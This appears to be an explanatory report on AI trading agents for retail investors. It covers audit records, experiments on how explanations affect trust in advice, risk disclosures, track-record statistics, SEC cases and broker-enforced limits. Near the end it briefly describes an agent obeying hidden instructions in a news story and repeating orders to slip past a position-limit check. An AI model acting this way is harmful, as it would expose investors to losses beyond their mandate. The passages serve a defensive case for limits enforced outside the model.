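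| Inputs | Recall headline, published 9:41:00, retrieved 10:02:10; share price $22.10 at 10:02:12; 20 shares held | Internal record; external for the broker's data | AI provider; broker for the price and holding |
| Model version | Model name and version, hidden instructions, temperature | Internal record | AI provider |
| Rationale | "The recall will probably hurt sales" | Agent's own account | AI provider and investor |
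| Mandate check | Shares only, no borrowing, at most 5 percent in one company: passed at 10:02:30 | Internal record | Broker, if its software runs the check |
| Order | Sell 20 shares at the market price, 10:02:31 | Internal record | Broker; AI provider has the agent's request |
| Approval | None required; investor turned approval off on June 3 | Internal record | Broker; investor can see the setting |
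| Broker confirmation | 20 shares sold at $22.05, total $441, 10:02:32 | External confirmation | Broker; investor gets a copy |

An investor who runs the agent on their own computer could also save the inputs and the agent's requests. Otherwise, the investor mainly has the rationale, which is the weakest evidence in the table, and the confirmation, which is the strongest. The broker may never see the headline, and the AI provider may never learn the sale price. Someone has to match the two companies' records, so the agent's request and the broker's order should carry the same reference number.

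The record also has to trace information through the agent's memory. Suppose the agent read the headline on Monday, stored the note "carmaker outlook poor" and sold on Thursday. Thursday's inputs would contain the note but not the headline. Unless the record links the order to the note and the note to the headline, a reviewer who learns that the headline was false can't tell which trades it affected.

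Research systems don't yet keep records this complete. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* looked for five items: timestamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version, and any human approval or change. The most complete study it reviewed recorded three. One person did the coding, often from summaries of the studies, so the count is provisional.

### What a record can prove

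With the full record, a reviewer can ask the publisher whether the recall headline was real. They can also confirm that the sale stayed within the mandate and that the investor had turned approval off, and compare the agent's count of 20 shares with the broker's figure. If the rationale had mentioned poor earnings, the reviewer could see that the agent had retrieved no earnings report. A provider could also write a readable explanation from the record, linking each statement to the entry that supports it.

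However, the record shows only that the headline was among the inputs, and the agent might have sold without it. Rerunning the agent with and without the headline can help settle this. If the agent sells in 85 of 100 reruns with the headline and in 30 of 100 without it, the headline makes a sale more likely, but this particular sale might still have happened without it.

If those rates are exact, at most 30 of the 85 sales would have happened without the headline, so at least 55 depended on it. At most 70 could have depended on it, because the agent kept the shares in only 70 of the runs without the headline. The chance that the headline made the difference to the investor's sale is therefore between 55/85 and 70/85, or 65 to 82 percent. More reruns would make the two rates more precise, but could not reduce this range to a single number.

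The reruns also need the same version of the model, which the AI provider may have changed or withdrawn by the time the investor complains. Inspecting the model's internal workings requires access to its weights, which many providers keep secret.

Finding the decisive step is hard even with a log of everything an agent did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a test, outside finance, of methods for diagnosing why teams of agents failed at a task. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of the failures, but no method identified the decisive step in more than 14.2 percent.

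## How explanations change investors' decisions

An investor who receives an accurate explanation still has to decide how to respond, for example by leaving the system running, changing its mandate or disconnecting it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes measures that researchers use to judge explanations, including understanding, trust, satisfaction and task performance. An explanation can improve one of these while making another worse.

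Four outcomes matter for an investor: comprehension, trust, adoption and decision quality. Comprehension means that if an app explains that it sold a carmaker's stock because a strong stock had become volatile, the investor can predict what it would do with another strong stock that turns volatile. Trust is an attitude, such as feeling comfortable relying on the app, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Adoption means using the app or following its advice. Decision quality depends on whether the investor follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

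A reassuring explanation can make investors more likely to trust and adopt a system without helping them understand it. If the system is faulty, they may over-rely on it, which means following its advice when it is wrong and they could have known better.

### The lemonade-stand experiment

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) tested explanations on 449 people in the US, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Participants earned 20 coins, worth 2 cents each, by doing simple arithmetic. They then ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. Each day they saw a weather forecast that was right 80 percent of the time, and chose how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, and unsold cups were worthless. Customers wanted 8 to 10 cups on a sunny day, 3 to 7 on a cloudy day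 and at most 2 on a rainy day.

From day 3, participants saw a recommendation after making their own choice and could switch to it. Everyone had the same adviser, but each participant saw one of five randomly assigned labels for it.

| Label | What the sentence told participants | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | A human adviser recommends 6 cups | 84 |
| No explanation | An algorithm recommends 6 cups | 104 |
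| Global | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands | 89 |
| Feature-based | It also uses the player's previous sales and market demand | 87 |
| Performance-based | It uses several years of data and has "90 percent certainty" | 85 |

The advice matched demand exactly until day 7. That day the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended 10 cups, but nobody bought any, so anyone who followed the advice lost about 5 coins, or 10 cents. After that, the advice was accurate again. From day 11, participants could also switch on an autopilot, which chose the number of cups without showing them the number first. On the last day, the researchers asked how much participants would pay to keep the advice.

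Across all groups, 60 percent followed the advice on day 3 and 85.5 percent on day 7. The day after the failure, only 61 percent did. The performance-based label had the highest rate on day 3, at 73 percent, compared with an average of 57 percent for the other algorithm labels.

The labels also affected how many people abandoned the adviser after it failed. Adoption fell by 41 percent in the group with no explanation, from a little over 90 percent of participants to 54 percent. It fell by 21 percent with the performance-based label and 16 percent with the feature-based one. Both differences from the unexplained group were barely statistically significant (p = 0.045 and 0.0498), and the researchers compared several labels on several days, which makes such results more likely to occur by chance. The global label did not differ significantly from the others.

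Participants also offered to pay an average of 1.77 coins for explained advice, compared with 1.01 for the algorithm without an explanation. Adoption jumped to 94 percent when the autopilot became available, only four days after the failure, counting people who still accepted each recommendation by hand. Ben David and colleagues attribute the jump to people's reluctance to make financial decisions, and note that the small stakes may also have contributed.

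### Loyalty after a failure

Each explanation in this experiment was a single sentence in which only the number of cups changed from day to day. None gave a reason for that day's number or described the real source of the advice, which the researchers had set to match demand. The task was also much easier to judge than stock trading, because participants learned every evening how many cups they should have made. An investor may need years to learn whether a trading system is any good.

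Staying with the adviser after day 7 could be sound judgment. Suppose a participant starts out 90 percent sure that the adviser is good, meaning right nine days in ten, and thinks that otherwise it is right only half the time. After four correct recommendations and one failure, the probability that it is good is

0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.95

Before the failure it was 0.99, so one bad day was a weak reason to leave. The performance-based label gave participants this reason to stay, because an adviser with 90 percent certainty should fail occasionally. But at least as many people stayed with the feature-based label, which gave no information about how often the adviser failed, so its effect looks more like persuasion.

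The experiment can't show whether the same sentences would have kept people following an adviser that had stopped working, because the adviser recovered in every group. It also didn't test whether people can spot bad advice, since recommending 10 cups on day 7 was sensible given the sunny forecast. People who followed that recommendation were unlucky rather than over-reliant.

### Bad advice in the Ontario experiment

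For the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the regulator and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, asked 7,771 Canadian adults in two waves to divide an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed income (such as bonds) and cash. Three questions about age, time horizon and attitude to risk sorted participants into conservative, balanced and growth investors. Most then received a suggested split from a person called Alex, an AI tool called Kai, or Alex using an AI tool. Some suggestions suited the investor's profile, and others were made plainly unsuitable, such as 75 percent in shares for a conservative investor.

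Participants followed Alex with the AI tool most closely. Their deviations from the suggestion were 8.9 percent smaller than with Alex alone, but the difference (p = 0.037) was not significant at the stricter threshold of 0.0125, which the regulator had set because it was making four comparisons. Deviations with Kai were 3.5 percent smaller than with Alex alone, and this difference was also not significant. People's response to bad advice did not depend significantly on who gave it.

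Deviations from sound suggestions were 74 percent smaller than deviations from unsound ones, which seems to show that people recognized bad advice. However, someone who ignored every suggestion would usually also end up closer to the sound one, because it resembles what investors choose anyway. The second wave included a group that received no suggestion, which allows a better comparison. These are the average percentages in shares:

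| Investor profile | Sound suggestion | Choice after sound suggestion | Choice with no suggestion | Choice after unsound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 80 | 63 | 57 | 50 | 15 |
| Balanced | 60 | 47 | 41 | 35 | 20 |
| Conservative | 20 | 28 | 35 | 45 | 75 |

Sound advice moved the average 6 or 7 percentage points in the right direction, and unsound advice moved it 6 to 10 points in the wrong direction. People showed some judgment, moving only 17 to 29 percent of the way toward the unsound suggestions but 26 to 47 percent of the way toward the sound ones. Even so, unsound advice led conservative investors to put an extra $2,000 of their $20,000 into shares. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the groups given sound advice took part about three months before the others.

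Participants' trust barely reflected the quality of the advice. It was moderately high in every group, and the largest difference between any two groups was 2.8 percent. People who received bad advice from Alex alone trusted it about as much as those who received good advice from Alex.

The experiment varied the source and soundness of the advice, but not the explanation. It therefore shows how badly people need help recognizing unsuitable advice, but not whether an explanation would help.

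### Experiments with language-model advice

About half of respondents in recent surveys use language models for personal financial advice, according to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether they act on the advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, saw a recommendation from a GPT-4 model and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on their portfolio's simulated results. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received an aggressive recommendation, and the rest received a cautious one. Half of each group also received a short paragraph of reasons for the recommendation.

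Participants' final portfolios reflected about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. The figure was 41 percent with reasons and 32 percent without, but this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The data are compatible with an effect of about −4 to +22 percentage points, so the reasons may have persuaded people somewhat or not at all. The recommendation changed how much risk participants took but had no detectable effect on their return for that risk. Neither recommendation was deliberately wrong, so the experiment could not test whether reasons help people reject errors.

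*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which bad advice arose by accident. The 60 participants with usable data came from a university, and each played an investor described in a short text. An adviser built on a small language model, Llama-3.1 8B, interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. Participants ranked the stocks, and the researchers measured how closely each ranking correlated with an expert's.

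The average correlation between participants' stock rankings and the expert's was only 0.11 when the adviser did not use the investor's preferences. It rose to 0.48 when the adviser used preferences it had mostly identified correctly, but fell to −0.23 when it had got them wrong, so participants tended to favor the unsuitable stocks. Yet they rated the personalized and impersonal advisers almost equally for trust. In another comparison, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings agreed less with the expert's when they used the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26).

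However, the adviser's misunderstandings may not have caused the poor rankings, because a participant who misread the investor's description could have both misled the adviser and ranked the stocks badly without its influence. Newer models probably misunderstand investors less often, but that would not make it easier for people to notice when it happens.

### Monitoring and delegation in robo-advice

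Studies of real accounts provide better evidence about how investors monitor their portfolios than about what they understand. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a robo-adviser that a French asset manager added to workplace savings plans in 2017. The robo-adviser recommended a portfolio and emailed clients when their holdings drifted too far from the target, but clients decided whether to act. The paper compares clients who took up the service with others who started to sign up and then declined.

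Subscribers logged in about 0.3 more times a month, compared with an average of one. An alert reduced the gap between a client's actual and target share in equities by 4.6 percentage points, compared with an average gap of 6.2 points. Annual returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points, but Bianchi and Brière attribute the gain to clients' changing exposure to standard market risks. Clients were less likely to follow the recommendations when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, and many people find it hardest to buy shares at such times.

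These clients monitored their accounts more, but the study did not test whether they understood the service better. An alert that a portfolio is off target also prompts action without explaining the adviser's method. Clients chose whether to subscribe, so those who did may already have been more interested in investing. In *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Bianchi said it was still an open question whether the extra engagement would produce lasting financial skill.

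In a laboratory experiment in Munich, described in *Financial Education and Digital Asset Management*, Litterscheidt and Streich (2020) found that participants who received detailed information about the investment principles behind a robo-adviser were more willing to let it make their decisions. These participants also diversified more when they invested on their own, which suggests that they had learned something useful.

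### Differences in financial knowledge

Investors who know little about finance have the most to gain from explanations, but they may be the least able to recognize a bad one. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, some participants confused growth stocks, which investors buy for fast-growing profits, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company earns or owns. An investor who asks an adviser for the wrong kind may receive a clear, logical explanation for a portfolio that does not suit them.

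*AI Financial Advice* found that language models' recommendations varied with users' financial literacy, partly because users asked different questions and partly because the models responded differently to otherwise identical prompts. A novice might therefore receive different advice, as well as having more trouble judging it.

Overconfidence may also make investors less willing to follow an AI's recommendation. In the Korean experiment, 27 percent of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but this was true for only 3 percent. Those who wrongly believed it moved their portfolios 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. The difference remained after Choi and colleagues controlled for financial literacy and understanding of the task. However, this is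 only a correlation, and participants stated their beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

In France, older, male and wealthier clients were only slightly more likely than others to rebalance after an alert, Bianchi told the Toulouse School of Economics. None of these results shows which types of explanation suit beginners and which suit experienced investors. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same explanations and compare how well they reject bad advice.

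### Persuasion and the detection of errors

The evidence that explanations mainly persuade comes from effects that do not seem to depend on useful information. In the lemonade game, people offered 76 percent more for the same advice when it came with a sentence about data. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large savings bank followed AI advice more closely when a banker was involved. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, reports that the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. Customers' beliefs about the quality of the advice did not explain the effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker was a "peripheral cue", something that makes advice more appealing without giving a reason to think it is right.

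Providers have a commercial reason to prefer explanations that keep customers, whether or not the explanations help customers decide. But explanations do not always persuade, since the written reasons in the Korean experiment had no detectable effect.

Better explanations could help people catch errors, but only if they look different when the advice is bad. The "90 percent certainty" label was the same every day, including day 7, so it could help someone decide whether to keep the adviser but not which recommendation to reject.

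An interface could show investors how inconsistent the model is on each recommendation. Choi and colleagues had the data to do this, because they ran each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio. The aggressive portfolio came up in 32 runs and the cautious one in 16. Participants never saw these figures, which would have given them a good reason not to treat the recommended percentages as precise.

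Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 bad. When the provider reruns the agent, it repeats 72 of the sound recommendations and 8 of the bad ones. An investor who follows only the repeated recommendations accepts 80, of which 10 percent are bad instead of 20 percent, but misses 8 sound ones. The method fails if the agent reliably repeats its mistakes, as happened with the small models that gave nearly the same answers every time but were mostly wrong.

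None of these experiments showed people a model's inconsistency, and only the lemonade label displayed uncertainty. The argument for such displays is therefore based mostly on reasoning like this and still needs a direct test.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A proper test would mix sound and deliberately wrong recommendations, and randomly vary the explanation that comes with each. Participants must be able to detect the errors from information on the screen. For example, a recommendation could break the investor's mandate or cite a headline that contradicts it. A later fall in the share price is weak evidence that the advice was wrong, because even good forecasts explain very little of a stock's monthly return.

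The researchers should then report how often people accept sound advice and how often they accept bad advice. This invented example assumes that accepting a sound recommendation gains $10 and accepting a bad one loses $30:

| Explanation | Sound advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Result if 20 of 100 are bad | Result if 40 of 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | $320 | −$60 |
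| Persuasive | 80% | 50% | $340 | −$120 |
| Reveals errors | 72% | 20% | $456 | $192 |

A persuasive explanation makes people accept more advice, both good and bad. This helps slightly when the adviser is usually right and does harm when the adviser is often wrong. A study with a good adviser could therefore find better decisions even if people learned nothing from the explanation. An explanation that reveals the adviser's errors helps whether the adviser is usually right or often wrong.

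Participants should make a choice before seeing any advice, and one group should receive no advice, so that researchers can tell whether the advice changed decisions or matched what people already wanted. In the first wave of the Ontario experiment, participants stayed closer to the unsound suggestions than to the sound ones because the unsound suggestions put 20 percent in cash, which is about what people wanted anyway.

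Some participants should also receive an empty explanation, such as "The algorithm analyzed the data carefully", and others a plausible explanation written for a different stock. If these raise adoption as much as the real explanation does, people are responding to being given an explanation rather than to its content. The researchers could measure comprehension by asking participants to predict what the system will do next, and measure trust with a separate questionnaire.

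The groups also have to be large enough to detect a change in how often people accept bad advice. If each person made one decision, detecting a drop from 40 to 30 percent would take about 350 people per group. The groups in the lemonade study had 84 to 104. A longer version with real accounts could also test how well people monitor an agent, by having it drift from its mandate in small, harmless steps and recording how long its owner takes to notice.

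## What risk disclosure should tell the investor

Investors usually receive explanations of trades after they have invested. They should receive a risk disclosure before then, while they can still decline, choose another product or invest less.

### Robinhood's warning

Robinhood ended its May 2026 announcement with a warning about agentic trading. It cited the risks of error and total loss, and said that agents' strategies may "move quickly" and do badly "under certain market conditions". The company also said customers were responsible for monitoring and for losses, although whether a warning can shift liability is a legal question.

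All of this is reasonable, but it does little to help an investor decide. Robinhood did not specify which market conditions it meant, how quickly an agent might lose money or how often agents make errors. The same text covers an agent that rebalances four index funds once a quarter and one that trades small stocks every hour. Customers also have to monitor strategies that Robinhood itself says may be hard to monitor. Earlier on the same page, the company promised customers "oversight over their agents 24/7" and suggested that active traders backtest a strategy and then deploy it, but did not mention that backtests can mislead.

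The warning mainly helps readers decide to deposit only what they can afford to lose. Robinhood's help page *Agentic Trading overview* more usefully states that a connected agent can trade in only one account but can read the balances, positions and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who doesn't want an AI company to see their other savings can use this to decide whether to connect an agent.

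Other brokers' warnings are similar. Finder reports that Webull offers its tools "as is" and makes customers responsible for checking every order. A customer who compared the two companies' warnings would not learn which company's agents lose more money.

Robinhood cannot predict the results of a strategy that a customer has not written yet, but it can report how many customers with agentic accounts have lost money so far, and how much. There are enough accounts to show this. According to Finder, the company reported that about 200,000 customers had opened them, with more than $1.6 billion in trades.

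### Loss percentages

European sellers of contracts for difference (CFDs) already have to publish a figure like this. A CFD is a bet on the price of an asset that the customer does not own, usually with leverage. With 20:1 leverage, a €100 deposit gains or loses as much as €2,000 of shares would, so a 5 percent fall in the price wipes out the deposit.

In 2018 ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, limited the leverage on contracts for difference (CFDs) sold to retail investors and required a risk warning. Better Regulation's *Annex II Risk warnings* reproduces one such rule, which requires each seller to state the percentage of its own retail accounts that lost money, recalculate it every three months, and print the warning at least as large as most of the surrounding text. National rules have since replaced ESMA's temporary one. Harneys' *ESMA reinforces investor protection in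 CFD compliance* (2026) reports that ESMA reminded firms in February 2026 that the national rules also apply to newer products that work like CFDs.

A specific figure lets customers compare sellers and products, and the differences can be large. CFA Institute (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of retail investors in Indian derivatives lost money in the year to March 2025, compared with about 60 percent of US retail futures traders over a different period.

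A disclosure of the percentage of accounts that lost money would need changes to suit agentic accounts that buy ordinary shares. In a strong year for the stock market, nearly all of them might make money, even those that did much worse than an index fund. The percentage also doesn't show whether the losers lost $10 or everything. A better disclosure, with invented figures, might be "62 percent of accounts did worse than an index fund after costs, and the typical account trailed it by 4 percentage points." The count should include accounts that customers closed during the year, because people often leave after losing money.

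### Whether warnings change decisions

Clearer warnings help people understand risks. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Participants who saw a more prominent warning that they could lose all their money answered more questions about the risks correctly than those who saw the standard warning, "your capital is at risk". They were also less likely to recommend the investment to a friend. In the second experiment, a short set of questions and answers improved understanding, but making people tick boxes or type responses added little. All the investments were hypothetical.

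The third experiment tested the forms on which UK investors declare that they are wealthy or experienced enough to buy high-risk products. More than half of participants who saw the standard form declared that they qualified, but only 16 percent of people in a separate survey said they did. Asking for written evidence reduced the share who declared that they qualified, but it stayed well above 16 percent. A ticked box is therefore weak evidence that a customer understands an agent's risks.

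Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The effect of risk warning content for contract for difference products*, compared existing CFD warnings with proposed new ones. The new warning on a web page improved understanding on two of three measures. A new warning in a social media advert made no difference on two measures, and on the third it brought no further improvement when the web page also had the new warning.

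Understanding a risk may not change what people do about it. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) tested behavior with 1,600 people in the US. Each participant chose between two simulated funds 60 times and received a bonus that depended on the returns. Both funds had the same expected return before fees, so the cheaper one was always the better choice. The table shows how often participants chose it.

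| Participants and funds | No warning | "Past performance does not guarantee future results" | "Funds with low fees have the highest future results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | not tested |
| Experienced, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Inexperienced, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning had no significant overall effect, and people with little financial knowledge did worse when they saw it. The sentence about fees probably worked because it was an instruction. But that makes it closer to advice than to a warning, and the researchers knew it was true because they had designed the funds. A broker doesn't know which agent will earn the most, but if accounts with fewer trades did better in its own data, it could tell customers that.

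Repeating a warning may also make it more effective. In *The salience of Informed Risk*, Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2021) offered 177 Italian students a choice between a sure 10 units of money and a series of lotteries. With no warning, 19.5 percent took the sure money. With one warning at the start, 12.5 percent did, but the difference was not significant. When a warning followed every choice, 38.5 percent did. That group could also revise each choice after the warning, which may explain part of the effect.

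The students who left may also have made a mistake. The highest and lowest prizes match those in a standard experiment in which the safer lottery would always have paid at least 40 units. If the researchers kept that design, the repeated warning led students to leave a better option.

Since July 2023, SEBI, India's securities regulator, has required brokers to tell customers that nine out of ten individual traders in stock futures and options lost money. Business Today's *Despite reforms, 91% of retail traders still lose money* (2025) reports that trading in index options, measured by the premiums buyers paid, was still 14 percent higher between December 2024 and May 2025 than two years earlier. The number of individual traders then fell by about 20 percent in the year to March 2026, according to IANS's *SEBI curbs retail F&O losses by 18 pc in FY26* (2026), but by then SEBI had also restricted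 the products, for example by making contracts larger. Because there was no comparison group without the warning, it is unclear whether the warning slowed the growth, but it clearly did not stop most people from trading.

*The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), from NISM, a training institute set up by SEBI, suggests that traders think the figure applies to other people. Of those who had lost more than 1 million rupees over three years, 88 percent kept trading, and more than 95 percent of them lost again. NISM proposes showing customers their own results after costs every time they log in, and testing this in randomized trials. A broker could similarly show an agent's owner a message such as "Your agent has lost $140 since June. An index fund would have gained $60."

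European field data can't isolate the effect of disclosing loss percentages, because ESMA introduced the disclosures together with leverage limits. Pelster studied how individual investors reacted to the limits and found evidence that they like to hold volatile assets, a preference that a risk warning might not change.

A warning can also deter people who would benefit from investing. TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) found that adding long-run returns to a warning raised the amount invested by 21 percent among women and 7 percent among men. TISA represents financial firms, which gain when people invest more, but its result shows why a warning that deters more people is not necessarily better.

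### How long a track record has to be

Many investors will pay more attention to an agent's past returns than to any warning. Suppose a strategy really is good, with an expected return 6 percentage points a year above cash and a volatility of 20 percent. If its returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that it trails cash in any one year is

P(Z < −6/20) = P(Z < −0.3) ≈ 38%

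where Z is a standard normal variable. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is 6/20, or 0.3.

To check whether an average return could be luck, researchers divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance causes in the average. The result is the t-statistic, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2. Over T years, the standard error is 20/√T, so if the strategy earns exactly its expected return,

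t = 6 / (20/√T) = 0.3√T

For t to reach 2, T has to be (2/0.3)², or about 44 years.

| Length of record | Chance that the good strategy trails cash |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 42% |
| 1 year | 38% |
| 5 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 17% |
| 44 years | 2% |

The same percentages apply to an equally volatile strategy that earns no more than cash on average. It has a 25 percent chance of beating cash by 6 points a year or more over five years. Customers who connected an agent when Robinhood launched the service in May 2026 had about six months of results by the end of November.

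The error in the average return depends on the number of years, even with daily returns. Daily returns provide about 250 times as many observations as annual ones, but this only makes the volatility estimate more precise. A strategy with a higher Sharpe ratio needs fewer years of returns, and at a ratio of 1 it needs four. But investors should compare a strategy with an index fund, which takes longer. If the strategy beats the index by 2 points a year on average, and the difference between their returns has a volatility of 10 percent, the ratio is 0.2 and the comparison takes 100 years.

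Advertised records are even weaker evidence. If 20 worthless strategies run independently for five years, the chance that at least one averages 6 points above cash is more than 99 percent. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite research on fund managers who start several funds, promote those that happen to do well and discard the rest. A platform with thousands of community strategies will have impressive records at the top of its list even if nobody on it has any skill.

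Returns may also be far from normally distributed. An agent that sells other investors protection against crashes might gain 1 percent in most months but have a 1 in 60 chance each month of losing 60 percent. There is a 67 percent chance that its first two years would contain only gains, which would turn $10,000 into about $12,700. After five years with one such loss, the same $10,000 would be worth about $7,200.

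An investor who knew that this agent sold crash protection would expect a large loss at some point, however smooth its record, but the returns alone would give no reason to expect one. A short record therefore shouldn't reassure someone who doesn't understand the strategy, and a long record may never exist, because providers will replace the model many times in 44 years.

### False claims and missing facts

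The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, has brought several cases over misleading disclosure. In March 2024 it settled with two advisers over their claims about AI. Delphia had claimed for several years that its machine learning used clients' data to choose investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts that it could not support. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

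A Delphia client who saw only trades and returns could not have discovered that the company's claims were false. Delphia made some of those claims in its SEC filings, so a formal document does not guarantee that a claim is true. Somebody independent has to inspect the system and confirm that it does what the provider claims.

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that worked but had a cost clients could not easily see. Schwab had advertised the service as free of advisory fees, but it kept at least 6 percent of each portfolio in cash, and nearly 30 percent in some. Schwab's bank lent out this cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that Schwab's own analyses had shown the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions.

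Clients could see the cash in their accounts but did not know that it reduced their expected returns while making money for Schwab. Schwab had attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". If a $10,000 portfolio holds 10 percent in cash and its other investments earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash, the client gives up $50 a year, the same as a 0.5 percent fee.

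In January 2025 Two Sigma, a large investment firm that trades by computer, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle an SEC case about changes to its models. The SEC found that employees had known by 2019 of weaknesses in some models that the firm did not fix until 2023, and that one employee had made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It is not a retail service, and a private investor would have even less chance than its clients of noticing such changes.

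### The content of a useful disclosure

A useful disclosure gives investors facts that could change how much they invest or whether they invest at all. This invented example is for a service that runs the small momentum network on a $10,000 account:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Backtested results | 8 points a year above cash, 2005–2024, after estimated costs; best of 120 versions tested |
| Live results | 2 points below cash over nine months, after costs; an index fund was 5 points above cash |
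| Costs | About $160 a year: $100 in fees and $60 in trading costs |
| Largest drawdown | 34 percent in the backtest, 12 percent live |
| Conditions of failure | Sells after sharp falls and misses quick recoveries |
| Model changes | Retrained on September 1; earlier live results belong to the previous version |
| Conflicts of interest | The provider earns more when the system trades more |
| What you cannot stop | Orders that the broker has already received |

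The provider should never join backtested and live results into one line on a chart. The backtest was chosen as the best of 120 attempts, and if a language model made the trades, its training data may have included what happened next. The live record has neither problem, but it is far too short to prove that the strategy works, and the provider should state this plainly in the disclosure.

The disclosure should state costs in dollars for an account of the customer's size, because a fixed charge takes a larger share of a small account. Roberts reports that Robinhood planned to offer its cheapest model free until the end of 2026 and to charge for the others by the amount of text they process. Executives expected the cost to be negligible for most transactions. But if an agent that does a lot of research cost $5 a month, it would take 3.5 percent a year from a $1,700 account, the average size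 for Robinhood's agentic customers. That is more than half of the 6-point expected return in the track-record example.

A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its previous peak, and it means more to an investor in dollars. A 34 percent drawdown turns $10,000 into $6,600, and the account then has to gain about 52 percent to recover. The 12 percent drawdown in live trading looks better mainly because it covers only nine months, which contain fewer bad markets than the 20 years covered by the 34 percent figure.

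The conditions under which the model fails are the hardest part of the disclosure to write but may be the most useful. If the disclosure warns that the model may miss a market recovery, an investor who would hate that could choose an index fund instead.

Language-model agents also carry the risks of model changes and orders that cannot be stopped. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, undated terms for employees who tested an agent before its release, warns that the available models can change without notice and that pausing the agent does not cancel an order Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ, but an investor who plans to rely on the pause button needs to know before an emergency whether it cancels such orders.

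The same terms warn that customers who let the agent trade by itself may not see the quotes, disclosures and other information that normally appear when they place an order themselves. If only the agent uses the order screen, the customer won't see a warning there, so the provider has to show it when the customer sets up the agent and again whenever the model, the costs or the risks change.

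## Limits, approvals and stopping a trading system

Unlike a risk warning, a limit can block a bad order from an agent, as long as something other than the agent enforces it.

### One order from mandate to execution

Suppose an investor with $50,000 puts $10,000 into a separate account for an agent. The mandate restricts the agent to US shares, bans borrowing and caps any one company at 20 percent of the account. The agent holds $500 of the carmaker's shares, priced at $25 each, and decides to buy 100 more.

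The broker's software can check this order before sending it to the market. It can confirm that the mandate permits the carmaker's shares and that the account has the $2,500 in cash. It can then work out the largest number of shares that the position limit allows:

n = (cA − h) / p

Here c is the cap, A is the value of the account, h is the value of the existing holding plus any pending purchases, and p is the share price. The result is (0.2 × 10,000 − 500) / 25, or 60 shares, so the software rejects the order or cuts it to 60. If h left out pending purchases, the agent could send the 60-share order three times within a second, pass the check each time and end up with half the account in the carmaker.

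A limit on purchases does not stop a holding from growing past that limit when its price rises. If a $2,000 holding in a $10,000 account doubles while everything else stays the same, its share of the account rises from a fifth to a third, although no order broke the limit. The mandate should therefore state whether the agent has to sell the excess.

An order that passes these checks may go to a preview, which shows the expected cost and any warnings, and then to the owner for approval. A preview alone does not mean that the owner has approved the order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places an order. The agent uses both, so it could receive a warning that its owner never sees.

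The broker notifies the owner after the agent has made a trade, which is too late to prevent it. The owner can then sell what the agent bought and disconnect the agent to prevent further trades.

### Limits in the instructions and limits at the broker

The investor could type the 20 percent cap into the agent's instructions, or the broker could build it into the account. The language model processes a typed cap along with other text when it writes an order. It may add up the holdings wrongly, lose track of the cap during a long task or follow hidden instructions in a news story instead. The broker's software would only compare two numbers, so the cap would work the same way whatever the model had read. In the TradeArena tests, similar software, separate from the model, cut GPT-5.5's oversized targets.

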